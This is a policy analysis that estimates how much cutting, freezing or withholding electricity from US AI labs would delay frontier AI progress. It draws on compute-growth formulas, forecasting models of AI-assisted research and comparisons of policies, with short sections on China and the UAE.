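Suppose half of the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, on a log scale, comes from growing compute and would disappear under a freeze. Algorithms would then improve 1.7-fold a year, and the combined gain with better chips would be 2.4-fold. The power needed for a 1 GW run would fall to 410 MW after one year and 170 MW after two. If 88% of the gain from algorithms disappeared, the combined gain would be only 1.6-fold a year, and the run would still need 390 MW after two years. That is close to the worst case for the labs, because the 88% includes the switch to transformers, which would also have helped a lab with fixed compute. At that rate, the power needed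 for a model that takes 1 GW today would fall below 75 MW after about five and a half years, compared with 1.8 years if the full threefold gain continued.

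## How much would AI progress slow if labs had less power?

Chips and methods keep improving, so a lab that loses power can eventually get back to where it was, and the effect of the cut is a delay. By a simple estimate, halving a lab's power sets it back about three months if its growth then resumes, and a 90% cut sets it back about 11 months. The delays are longer if power stays at the lower level, and longer still if labs need a lot of compute to find better methods. Researchers disagree most about whether AI systems could do enough of the research to make up for the missing compute.

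### A formula for the delay

Suppose effective compute grows g-fold a year, and a government cuts power to a fraction f of its former level. The delay in years is:

ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, g is their product, 13.5. Halving power then delays progress by about 3 months, and a 90% cut delays it by about 11 months. The lab stays that far behind its old path because it grows as fast as before.

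Growth would be slower if the government also kept the labs' power supply at the lower level. Without more power or longer runs, g falls to 1.4 × 3 = 4.2, the combined gain from better chips and algorithms. Regaining the old level would then take about 6 months if power were cut by half and 19 months if it were cut by 90%.

Freezing a lab's power at its current level slows its progress, even if the government cuts nothing. The lab's effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold, so it doubles every 5.8 months instead of every 3.2. On a logarithmic scale, this is about 55% of the former growth rate (ln 4.2 / ln 13.5 ≈ 0.55). The lab is about 5 months behind its old path after one year and about 16 months behind after three.

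Both effects matter for a future milestone, such as the first model that can do a certain job. If the lab would have reached it in T years, the delay under a cut followed by a freeze is:

T × (ln 13.5 ÷ ln 4.2 − 1) + ln(1/f) ÷ ln 4.2

The freeze delays a milestone one year away by about 10 months, and halving the power adds another 6. For a milestone three years away, the freeze adds 29 months and the halving still adds only 6. A government that can hold power flat for several years therefore causes more delay by doing so than by halving it once.

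The formula leaves out a lot. It assumes that:

- a model's ability depends only on effective compute, so labs never run short of data or anything else;
- the largest run shrinks in proportion to the lab's power, although a lab could protect that run by giving up other work;
- labs find no replacement power;
- runs stay the same length, and chips stay equally busy;
- labs can swap old chips for new ones fast enough to gain 40% in efficiency each year;
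- algorithms improve threefold a year however little power the labs have;
- each new model starts from nothing, although a lab keeps its best model and can go on training it;
- losing half the power means losing half the computing.

The last assumption can be badly wrong, because a lab would switch off its least efficient chips first. If a lab that split its power equally between H100s and Rubin chips lost half its power, it could turn off the H100s and lose only about 16% of its 8-bit computing capacity, which would delay it by less than a month.

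The assumed growth rates matter less than one might expect. Across the plausible range of algorithmic progress, from 2.1-fold to tenfold a year, halving labs' power would delay progress by 2 to 4 months if growth then resumed. If power were frozen instead, progress would continue at 48–69% of its former rate.

Compute growth may slow without any government action. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will prefer to scale up in steps of about tenfold and check the returns each time, and that each step takes longer to prepare than the last. If training compute grew only threefold a year, freezing labs' power would leave 65% of the growth rate instead of 55%, since there would be less growth to lose. But halving their power would set them back nearly 4 months instead of 3, because slower-growing labs take longer to recover.

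### If better algorithms depend on compute

The most doubtful assumption is that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. If a freeze removed half of the algorithmic gain on a log scale, labs would keep 34% of their former growth rate. They would need 9 months to regain their old level after a 50% cut and 31 months after a 90% cut.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and treats compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. It measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that this horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

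In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

yearly growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute a lab uses for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. So if compute grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon eventually grow half as fast too.

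Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower compute growth would delay AI progress, using a slowdown implied by OpenAI's spending forecasts rather than a power cut. They reconstructed the company's research and training compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then applied its forecasts through 2030. In this projection, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

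A test of the model compared members of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same methods at several sizes. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. A single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for the amount of training data. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and if that flattening is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

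This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test the more contested link between experimental compute and better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the second link, and that this assumption rules out rapid progress through software alone. Counting human researchers as well makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute still slows progress by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

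If labs' power supply stopped growing, their compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. By the proportional rule, progress would fall to 22% of its former rate, so a milestone one year away would take four and a half years.

That is too pessimistic for near milestones, because algorithmic progress doesn't slow at once. If λ is 1, it completes half of its adjustment in about five months when compute grows 4.5-fold a year, but takes about two years when compute grows 1.4-fold. For a lab whose algorithms initially improve threefold a year, solving the equation puts the milestone at three years instead of one. The delay grows from two years to nearly four if the government also halves the lab's power, and to more than eight if it cuts the power by 90%.

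### When AI does part of the research

Whitfill and colleagues leave out AI systems that speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, includes them in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In this model, AI first takes over coding and then develops research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste helps longer because it makes each experiment more useful. Some of the model's inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

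Simulations in 2026 used a modified version of this model to compare two labs at the same level of AI ability, one whose compute was then frozen and one whose compute was cut by 90% and held there. The second lab progressed about six times more slowly (median; 80% interval 3.5 to 8). If the cut came two years before AI could do all the coding, the median slowdown was closer to five times. At the sixfold median, a milestone that would take one year on frozen compute would take about six years after a 90% cut, a delay of about five years.

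The slowdown is less than tenfold because the lab partly makes up for missing compute with better software. Let k be the factor by which compute falls, M the factor by which research effort falls, and b a measure of how quickly better software gets harder to find. In the long run:

slowdown = M^(1/(1+b)) × k^(b/(1+b))

If software improvements never got harder to find, b would be zero and only the loss of research effort would matter. If they got harder very quickly, software could not help and progress would slow by the full factor of ten. AI researchers polled for the model thought that a tenfold change in experimental compute changes research effort by a factor of about 2.5. With that estimate and b at about 1.7, the formula gives the median slowdown of six times. It gives a slowdown of 1.7 times for a 50% cut and 2.9 times for a 75% cut.

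The simulations rest on several acknowledged simplifications. They assume that the lab cuts experiments, automated researchers and final training runs equally, though it might do better to protect some of them. They also treat AI progress as one training run that never restarts. If new abilities require labs to start over with a new design, the true slowdown is somewhat larger. The formula assumes the same relation between compute and research effort across the whole tenfold range, which is less certain today, while people still do much of the work. Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the current rate of software progress, which nobody knows well.

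These simulations also cut only research and training compute. If a lab that uses half its power to serve customers stopped serving them first, a 90% cut in its total power would leave it with a fifth of its research compute, and progress would slow by a factor of about 3.5 instead of six.

In the same model, the slowdown from a freeze alone depends on when the freeze starts. With inputs chosen by one of the group's forecasters, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the model predicted that AI would fully automate coding in 2030. If all compute growth stops at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, about a fourfold slowdown. If growth stops at the start of 2029, full automation takes another 2.2 years instead of 1.2.

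A later freeze causes less delay because algorithmic progress slows only gradually, so a milestone that is already close arrives before most of the slowdown. A power freeze would also slow progress less than these cases, which assume that labs gain no computing power even from more efficient chips. The dates are outdated, since the group now expects AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

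### Could AI researchers manage without more compute?

If AI could improve its own software fast enough, progress might accelerate even on a fixed power supply, which is often called a software-only intelligence explosion. Withholding power would then delay progress only briefly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI can do all AI research, software will progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The estimate is based partly on surveys of AI researchers about how much a shortage of compute would hold back such systems. If software had been improving threefold every year, at eight times that pace it would improve threefold every month and a half. A lab could then make up for a 90% cut in power in about three months, provided the cut didn't slow the research too.

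That condition depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. More careful researchers might pick better experiments and need fewer of them, but at some point they have to test their ideas, which takes compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle the matter by measuring how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from people to compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries.

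Economists measure how easily researchers can replace compute, and vice versa, with an elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a lab can largely make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back progress. Whitfill and Wu first estimated 2.58, which would make a software-only explosion possible. They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could support near the scale of the largest models, which need more compute each year, and got −0.10, statistically no different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

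Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on 27 observations and on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that every lab's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. If that ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both worked on, calls the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer theoretical model but leaves limits on training and experimental compute to future research.

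*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead examines how much more productive AI research becomes with each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model ability. For acceleration to sustain itself without growth in compute or human labor, the gain must be at least 15% per point. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents launched, which is below the threshold but has been rising.

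#### Can AI choose better experiments?

The 9% leaves out any improvement in research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of that improvement by giving models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran everyone's code.

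Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert on each task, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model, the model's estimated chance that better research taste alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%.

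They also added it to the calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. With that addition, progress on fixed compute sustains itself across most of the plausible range if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Experiments probably take a larger share than that at today's leading labs.

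There are good reasons not to apply the 2.3 directly to a lab that has lost power. An efficiency of two means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip, which doesn't mean a lab would need half as many chips. The quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The tasks also come with quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, an earlier model's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks that drop could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new method, but none of the experts' did either.

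AI agents that do research need power for their own thinking as well as for their experiments. The compute limit in *TasteVal* doesn't count that thinking. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which at most $100 was for the experiments' chip time. The rest was for the agents, at the prices customers pay. A lab short of power would have to divide it between the experiments and the agents.

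#### Signs that AI is already speeding up research

The best evidence that AI researchers matter outside benchmarks comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that a change in the growth of training compute does not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup.

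In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI has progressed about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. This inference was the main reason they moved their forecast for superhuman AI researchers to 2027.

If the 1.7-fold speedup is right and comes entirely from better algorithms, then in the simple model algorithms would improve about 19-fold a year. With power frozen, progress would continue at 74% of the new rate, which is still about a quarter faster than before the speedup. Labs would regain their pre-cut level in less than 3 months if their power were halved, and in 8 to 9 months if it were cut by 90%.

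But this assumes that AI researchers would be as useful on a fixed power supply. METR's finding can't show that, because Anthropic was adding compute quickly throughout the period, so its AI researchers always had more chips for their experiments. The AI Futures Project expects experimental compute to become the main constraint as AI takes over more of the work. A lab might respond by choosing research that needs fewer large experiments, but the AI Futures Project's model doesn't include this.

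Labs seem likely to make up for some of the lost power by using AI models as researchers, since models are already getting more from each experiment. The models would have to improve much further to cancel a 90% cut, and a lab that kept its power would benefit from them too.

### Delay by size of cut

The table gives the delay to a milestone that labs would otherwise reach in one year. Except in the first row, power stays frozen after the cut. Labs replace none of the lost power, and every row assumes research and training lose the same share of their power as the lab as a whole.

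The row with AI-accelerated research uses the 1.7-fold speedup and assumes that losing power wouldn't weaken it. The row in which algorithms depend entirely on compute uses the equation from Whitfill and colleagues with λ set to 1. The last row multiplies the AI Futures Model's slowdown from the 2029 freeze by its slowdown from each cut, so it combines simulations with different inputs. Its 10-year figure has a range of roughly 5 to 14 years.

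The two middle rows seem most plausible for a freeze or a halving, because algorithmic progress probably depends partly on growing compute. For a 90% cut, the models' estimates differ too much for any single figure to be reliable.

| Model | Freeze, no cut | 50% cut | 75% cut | 90% cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth resumes after the cut | 0 years | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 0.9 years |
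| Freeze, with AI-accelerated research | 0.4 years | 0.6 years | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |
| Freeze, algorithms improve threefold a year | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Freeze, half of algorithmic progress lost | 1.9 years | 2.7 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Freeze, algorithms depend entirely on compute | 2.0 years | 3.8 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| AI Futures Model, no growth in compute | 0.8 years | 2.1 years | 4.4 years | 10 years |

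## How many gigawatts would have to be withheld, and for how long?

To stall the five leading American labs through 2027, the US government would have to withhold about 20 GW from them by the end of the year, leaving them less than 2 GW combined. That 20 GW is about 1.6% of the country's generating capacity but more than 90% of the power the labs would otherwise have, and the limit on the labs' power would have to keep falling. Milder policies would mostly delay the labs by a few months.

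### The starting figures

US AI data centers have 20 to 34 GW of facility power, so this calculation assumes the midpoint, 27 GW, at the start of 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI probably use about half of it, or 14 GW. Without restrictions, the total would grow by perhaps 10 GW during the year. That estimate lies between the 6 GW of growth expected on a path to 50 GW in 2030 and the 15 GW expected on a path to the 100 GW that Ostrovsky thinks possible. If the five labs take 8 GW of the 10 GW, they end the year with 22 GW.

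The 2030 calculation starts with EPRI's figure of 50 GW, which now looks cautious, and assigns 35 GW of it to the labs. Their share should keep rising. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to about 80% in five years. If capacity grew by 40% during 2030, the national total would reach 70 GW, and the labs would have 49 GW of it.

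A lab's delay after one year of a policy is then roughly:

ln(power without the policy ÷ power with it) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Annual growth in effective compute is the growth in the labs' power multiplied by 1.4 for better chips and by 3 for better algorithms. Effective compute therefore grows 6.6-fold in 2027 and 5.9-fold in 2030. Both rates are lower than the 13.5-fold used for the earlier delay estimates, which assumed that training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year.

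The formula gives the lower figure in each range below. The upper figure assumes that half of algorithmic progress, on a log scale, depends on growth in power supply, and that labs lose that half in proportion to the growth in supply they lose. No delay can exceed the time the policy has lasted, because a lab keeps the models it already has.

### Diverting power to a public project

A public project that needed 7.4 GW would take 0.6% of US generating capacity. Berg and Ho point out that developers already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas plants in 2027 that were not in the 2021 plans. Those plants alone could supply the project.

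Whether this slows private labs depends on whose power the project takes. If it comes from plants that would have served other customers, the labs lose nothing. But Berg and Ho expect much of the new gas power to go to data centers anyway. If the project took all 7.4 GW from the labs' expected growth in 2027 and the labs replaced 1.4 GW of it, they would end the year with about 16 GW instead of 22 and would be 2 to 4 months behind.

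By 2030 the same 7.4 GW would be 15% of US AI capacity. Withholding it would delay the labs by about a month at most, and they could easily keep their largest runs going.

However, 7.4 GW is probably too low for the project Berg and Ho describe. The project would have the computing power of 27 million H100 chips. At 1,275 watts each, plus 10% for overhead, that many H100s would need 38 GW, and two years of improvement in chip efficiency would reduce this to about 19 GW. Berg and Ho also multiply by 0.4 for utilization, which gives 7.4 GW. But chips waiting for data still draw much of their power, and the site needs enough capacity for when all the chips are under heavy load. Without the utilization factor, the estimate is 18.5 GW.

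New sites suggest a figure in between. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. If Hyperion at that point is the 1.7 GW first phase of a Meta site that Ostrovsky describes, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need about 12 GW at the same power per H100 equivalent.

Berg and Ho's project would hurt private labs more by taking their chips than by withholding power. In July 2025, they projected that 27 million H100-equivalents would be most of the AI hardware in the country by the end of 2027. The world's stock has since grown much faster. It was about 20 million at the end of 2025, and according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach 135 million by the end of 2027, of which the US might have 70 to 100 million. A project using 27 million would then take between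 a quarter and two-fifths of American AI chips, and the labs could train frontier models on the rest.

### Refusing new connections

If the government refused all new AI connections from the start of 2027 and also stopped sites that are nearly finished, it would withhold about 10 GW by the end of the year. Turning away only new applicants would withhold almost nothing in 2027, because builders have already started most of the capacity due that year.

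Under the stricter version, the labs would have about 15.4 GW at the end of the year, including replacements, and would be 2 to 5 months behind. A one-year refusal in 2030 would withhold about 20 GW, but labs would replace power faster by then, at around 4 GW a year. They would fall 2 to 4 months behind.

The result depends most on how fast the labs would otherwise have grown. OpenAI's power has been tripling each year, but Epoch AI reports that the company expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which would only about double its power that year. If all five labs would otherwise have tripled their power in 2027, the delay grows to 5 to 7 months.

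A three-year refusal ending at the start of 2030 would delay the labs by 3 to 8 months if US AI capacity would otherwise have reached 50 GW, and by 7 to 14 months if it would have reached 100 GW, including 70 GW for the labs. Replacement power limits the delay in both cases, since labs could recover nearly 9 GW in three years.

Smaller AI companies would be hurt more than the leading labs. A startup without a data center could not get one, while an established lab would keep all its sites and could outbid smaller rivals for rented computing power. Construction companies would also lose business, and towns would lose tax revenue they had expected.

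### Cutting only the largest training sites

Based on Epoch AI's projections, the six largest US sites at the start of 2027 should be Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. Together they need about 7 GW of facility power, half of what the five labs have.

If a government cut off all six for a year, the loss of power alone would put the labs 2 to 4 months behind. They would also need time to move their largest runs. An 800 MW run could be split across several of the remaining sites, but it would need fast links between them, and a lab that hadn't already built these might wait months for them. If the lab could not connect enough sites within the year, its next frontier model could be up to 12 months late.

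Some labs would lose much more computing than others. Google DeepMind does most of its work at many medium-sized sites. Epoch AI lists about 20 of them, none with more than 330,000 H100-equivalents before 2027, and Google has already trained models across several metropolitan areas. Google DeepMind would lose little and could overtake its rivals. SpaceXAI would lose most of its computing, which is concentrated in Memphis.

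In Memphis, the government would have to cut off the gas supply to the Colossus sites' own turbines as well as their grid connection.

Most of the labs' research would continue at other sites. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* notes that experiments use chips less fully than final runs, because jobs fail and researchers pause between jobs. A lab that lost its biggest site could therefore make up some of the lost computing by scheduling its experiments more tightly.

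Suppose five labs each have a 4 GW training site in 2030. EPRI expects several competing runs of up to 5 GW each. Cutting off all five sites would withhold 20 GW and delay the labs by 3 to 6 months. A single 9 GW run, the middle forecast for that year, would be easier to stop because few combinations of smaller sites could replace it.

### Cutting all AI data centers

A complete cut in 2027 would withhold 27 GW at the start of the year and 37 GW by the end, as new sites also went without power. A cut in 2030 would withhold 50 GW at first and 70 GW by the end of the year. If the government also shut down the sites' own power plants, the labs would lose nearly a full year for each year the cut lasted, though computing they already had abroad would let a little work continue.

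If the government instead halved the power of every AI data center and allowed no growth, the labs would be 7 to 11 months behind after a year, assuming they lost the same share as everyone else. But they could rent computing from companies that value it less. In 2027 the 13.5 GW left would be almost as much as the five labs started with, and if they used all of it, their delay would be only 3 to 7 months.

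Either version would affect far more than frontier models, because companies also use AI chips for video generation, biology and robotics. Customers would feel the loss quickly because they already want more computing than they can get. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to supply them is growing 3.4-fold. It predicts that shortages will raise the price of the best models and push everyday users toward smaller ones.

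The economy would also lose investment. AI data centers, hardware and networking accounted for 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### The policies compared

The first figure in each pair is for 2027 and the second is for 2030. Every policy lasts one year, and shares are relative to today's 1,300 GW of generating capacity.

| Policy | Withheld by year-end | Share of US capacity | Replaced | Labs' delay in months | Who else loses |
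| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diverting the labs' power to a public project | 7.4 / 7.4 GW | 0.6% / 0.6% | 1.4 / 4 GW | 2–4 / about 1 | The labs' customers |
| Refusing new AI connections | 10 / 20 GW | 0.8% / 1.5% | 1.4 / 4 GW | 2–5 / 2–4 | Smaller AI companies, builders, towns |
| Cutting the largest training sites | 7 / 20 GW | 0.5% / 1.5% | 1.4 / 4 GW | 2–4 / 3–6 | Customers served from those sites |
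| Halving power for all AI data centers | 24 / 45 GW | 1.8% / 3.5% | None | 7–11 / 7–11 | Nearly all users of AI |
| Cutting off all AI data centers | 37 / 70 GW | 2.8% / 5.4% | None | 12 / 12 | All users of AI, and investors |

The second table changes the assumption that matters most for each policy.

| Policy | Changed assumption | Delay in 2027 | Delay in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversion | The project needs 18.5 GW, all of it from the labs | 10–12 months | 2–6 months |
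| Refusing connections | Labs would have tripled their power in 2027, or doubled it in 2030 | 5–7 months | 3–6 months |
| Largest sites | Labs can't link smaller sites within the year | Up to 12 months | Up to 12 months |
| Halving all AI power | The five labs buy all the power that is left | 3–7 months | 5–8 months |
| Cutting off all AI power | The labs' own power plants keep running | 10–12 months | 9–12 months |

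### How much it would take to stop progress

None of the partial policies keeps the labs from training better models. To stop them, a government has to prevent each lab's largest training run from producing a more capable model than it can now, even if the lab gives up all its other work for that run.

The largest runs at the start of 2027 draw about 0.8 GW. After a year of progress in chips and algorithms at the middle rates, a lab could match such a run with 0.19 GW. The government could therefore leave the five labs only about 1 GW in total, or 1.7 GW if half of the algorithmic progress depended on growing power. The labs would otherwise have had 22 GW, so the government would have to withhold 20 to 21 GW.

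In 2030, with five training runs of 4 GW each, the state could leave the labs 5 to 8 of their 49 GW at the end of the year and would have to withhold the other 41 to 44 GW, a little over 3% of today's national capacity. Labs could also train for nine months instead of 100 days, which would lower the amount the state could safely leave them to around a third of these figures in 2027.

The government would also need to stop the labs from renting other companies' data centers. In 2027 those companies would have about 15 GW, and one lab could match its earlier frontier run with just over 1% of that. So the government would have to ration all AI computing or know who was using it.

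### When the first gigawatts change nothing

A data center needs both chips and power, and extra supply of one is useless without the other. If a lab can get more power than its chips need, it has slack, and a government has to withhold the slack before it has any effect:

power the lab actually loses = power withheld − slack

The loss is zero if the slack is larger than the capacity withheld. Suppose the five labs could get 22 GW by the end of 2027 but had enough chips for only 18 GW. Refusing connections would then delay them by about 1 month instead of 2, before counting any lost algorithmic progress. A lack of money would also reduce the delay, since a lab that can't pay for a data center loses nothing when a utility refuses to connect it.

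The evidence on whether power or chips are scarcer has shifted. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it was short of power and of finished buildings near power sources, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025). A year later, Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, which fits SemiAnalysis's view that chips could be the next shortage.

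A study of Anthropic by Epoch AI suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But Epoch AI also found that five large cloud companies were on track to invest more than the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. And once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's AI computing, they can't keep growing fourfold a year unless the whole industry more than doubles its spending each year. Spare power therefore seems more likely in 2030 than in 2027, so withholding a given number of gigawatts would probably achieve less in 2030.

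Slack also varies by company. Microsoft could have chips in storage while another company had an empty building, and a national total would not show either. Refusing power to the second company would have no effect until its chips arrived.

### Short outages

Training software regularly saves a copy of the model and its progress, so a lab that loses power can resume from the last copy. The time it loses is:

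length of the outage + work since the last save + time to restart

If a lab saves its training progress every hour and takes six hours to restart, a three-day outage delays training by at most three days and seven hours. Rent is about $11 billion a year per gigawatt, so the lab also wastes around $30 million for each day a 1 GW site is stopped. That is a substantial loss, but one a leading lab can afford.

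Many short outages delay training more than one long outage of the same total length. Under the same assumptions, a single 24-hour outage delays training by up to 31 hours, while 24 one-hour outages could delay it by 192 hours, or eight days. Even eight days would add only 8% to a 100-day run, and batteries or backup generators could cover many one-hour gaps. A government that wanted to disrupt training this way would have to interrupt it almost every day for months.

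### Outlasting the replacements

A denial weakens over time as labs find other power. In the middle estimate, a 10 GW denial that begins in 2027 shrinks to 8.6 GW after one year, 5.5 GW after two and 1.2 GW after three. Over those three years, the labs lose about 20 gigawatt-years, compared with 30 if they found no other power. Most of that loss comes in the first two years.

To keep private frontier AI developers 10 GW short throughout, the government would have to withhold 11.4 GW after one year, 14.5 GW after two and nearly 19 GW after three. It could instead block developers from replacing the withheld capacity.

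Even a constant shortage becomes less effective as labs get more out of each gigawatt. To stop the labs from passing their early-2027 level, the government would have to cut their combined power to 1 to 1.7 GW after one year and 0.2 to 0.7 GW after two. By then a lab could match an early-2027 frontier run in an ordinary medium-sized data center, so inspectors would have to look for sites of a few dozen megawatts.

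Unless a government can keep tightening the limit, withholding electricity would stop having much effect after perhaps one to two years. The government would need to use that time for whatever the delay was meant to allow, such as safety research or a treaty.

### Chips that wait for power

When the denial ends, labs may recover much faster than they would have grown, because they can keep buying chips while they wait.

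Companies already own many chips that aren't running. Epoch AI's worldwide total of 30 GW for the end of 2025 counts every AI chip sold by then, running or not. Epoch AI estimates that those chips had the computing power of 20 million H100s, of which only 12 to 16 million were in operation. At average power use, the idle chips would have needed 6 to 12 GW. They may have needed somewhat less, since idle chips are more likely to be new and the newest chips are the most efficient. Most were probably in transit or being installed, which happens even when power is plentiful.

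Microsoft's idle chips are better evidence of a power shortage. Techzine's *Power shortages hamper global AI expansion* reports that Microsoft had expensive Nvidia hardware in storage and that Amazon was also short of power, but it doesn't give the number of idle chips. In TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says "I don't have warm shells to plug into". He means buildings with power and cooling already in place, so electricity alone would not have been enough.

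So the speed of recovery depends on the kind of denial. If the government switches off finished data centers, labs can install stored chips as soon as it relents. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. But if the government has refused new connections, the buildings may not exist, and new ones take one to two years to build. A refusal could therefore delay labs for a year or more after it ended, unless developers had finished the buildings in the meantime.

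A complete cut for the whole of 2027 would leave the labs about 12 months behind at the end of it. If they had kept buying chips and had somewhere to put them, they could soon return to the computing power they would have had without the cut. The only lasting loss would then be the algorithmic progress they missed. If they missed half of it, they would stay 3 to 4 months behind, and if they missed all of it, 7 months. They would also need time for a new training run before the recovery showed up in a model.

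Labs would buy fewer chips if they expected a long denial. The racks for the 8 GW they would have added in 2027 cost about $120 billion, and lenders might refuse to finance hardware that was losing value in a warehouse. If the government announced that the denial would end after a year, labs would have a reason to stockpile chips. Setting no end date would discourage stockpiling, and chipmakers might then cancel factories. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and building an advanced one takes four to five, so the chip shortage could outlast the power shortage.

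### China

Withholding power is the wrong way to stall AI training in China, because companies there run out of chips long before they run out of electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to about a million H100s.

Even on inefficient Chinese chips, this computing needs little power by national standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. That is 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 kW at OpenAI's Abilene site. At the Huawei site's rate, a million H100-equivalents would need about 3 GW including overhead, less than 0.1% of China's generating capacity.

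China's government could therefore close hundreds of gigawatts of power plants without cutting power to an AI lab, as long as the labs kept their priority for electricity. It could easily cut off a specific data center, but rationing chips would give it the same control at lower cost.

More chips would increase China's AI capacity much faster than more power would. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would need about 4 GW of IT power, and China adds that much generating capacity in three days. If withholding power from AI training in the United States left Nvidia with unsold chips, pressure to allow such exports would probably grow, which could help Chinese labs.

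### A small host country

A small country can stop AI training on its own territory by withholding little of its generating capacity, but it can't stall the lab that runs the training. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's site there will have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028. EPRI lists the planned cluster at 1 GW, or 2% of the country's generating capacity.

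OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and has been increasing its computing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the site would provide about 4% of the company's total at the end of 2026. If the total then grew three- to fourfold in 2027, the site's share would be 7 to 10% at the end of that year. Cutting off the site would set OpenAI back by two to three weeks.
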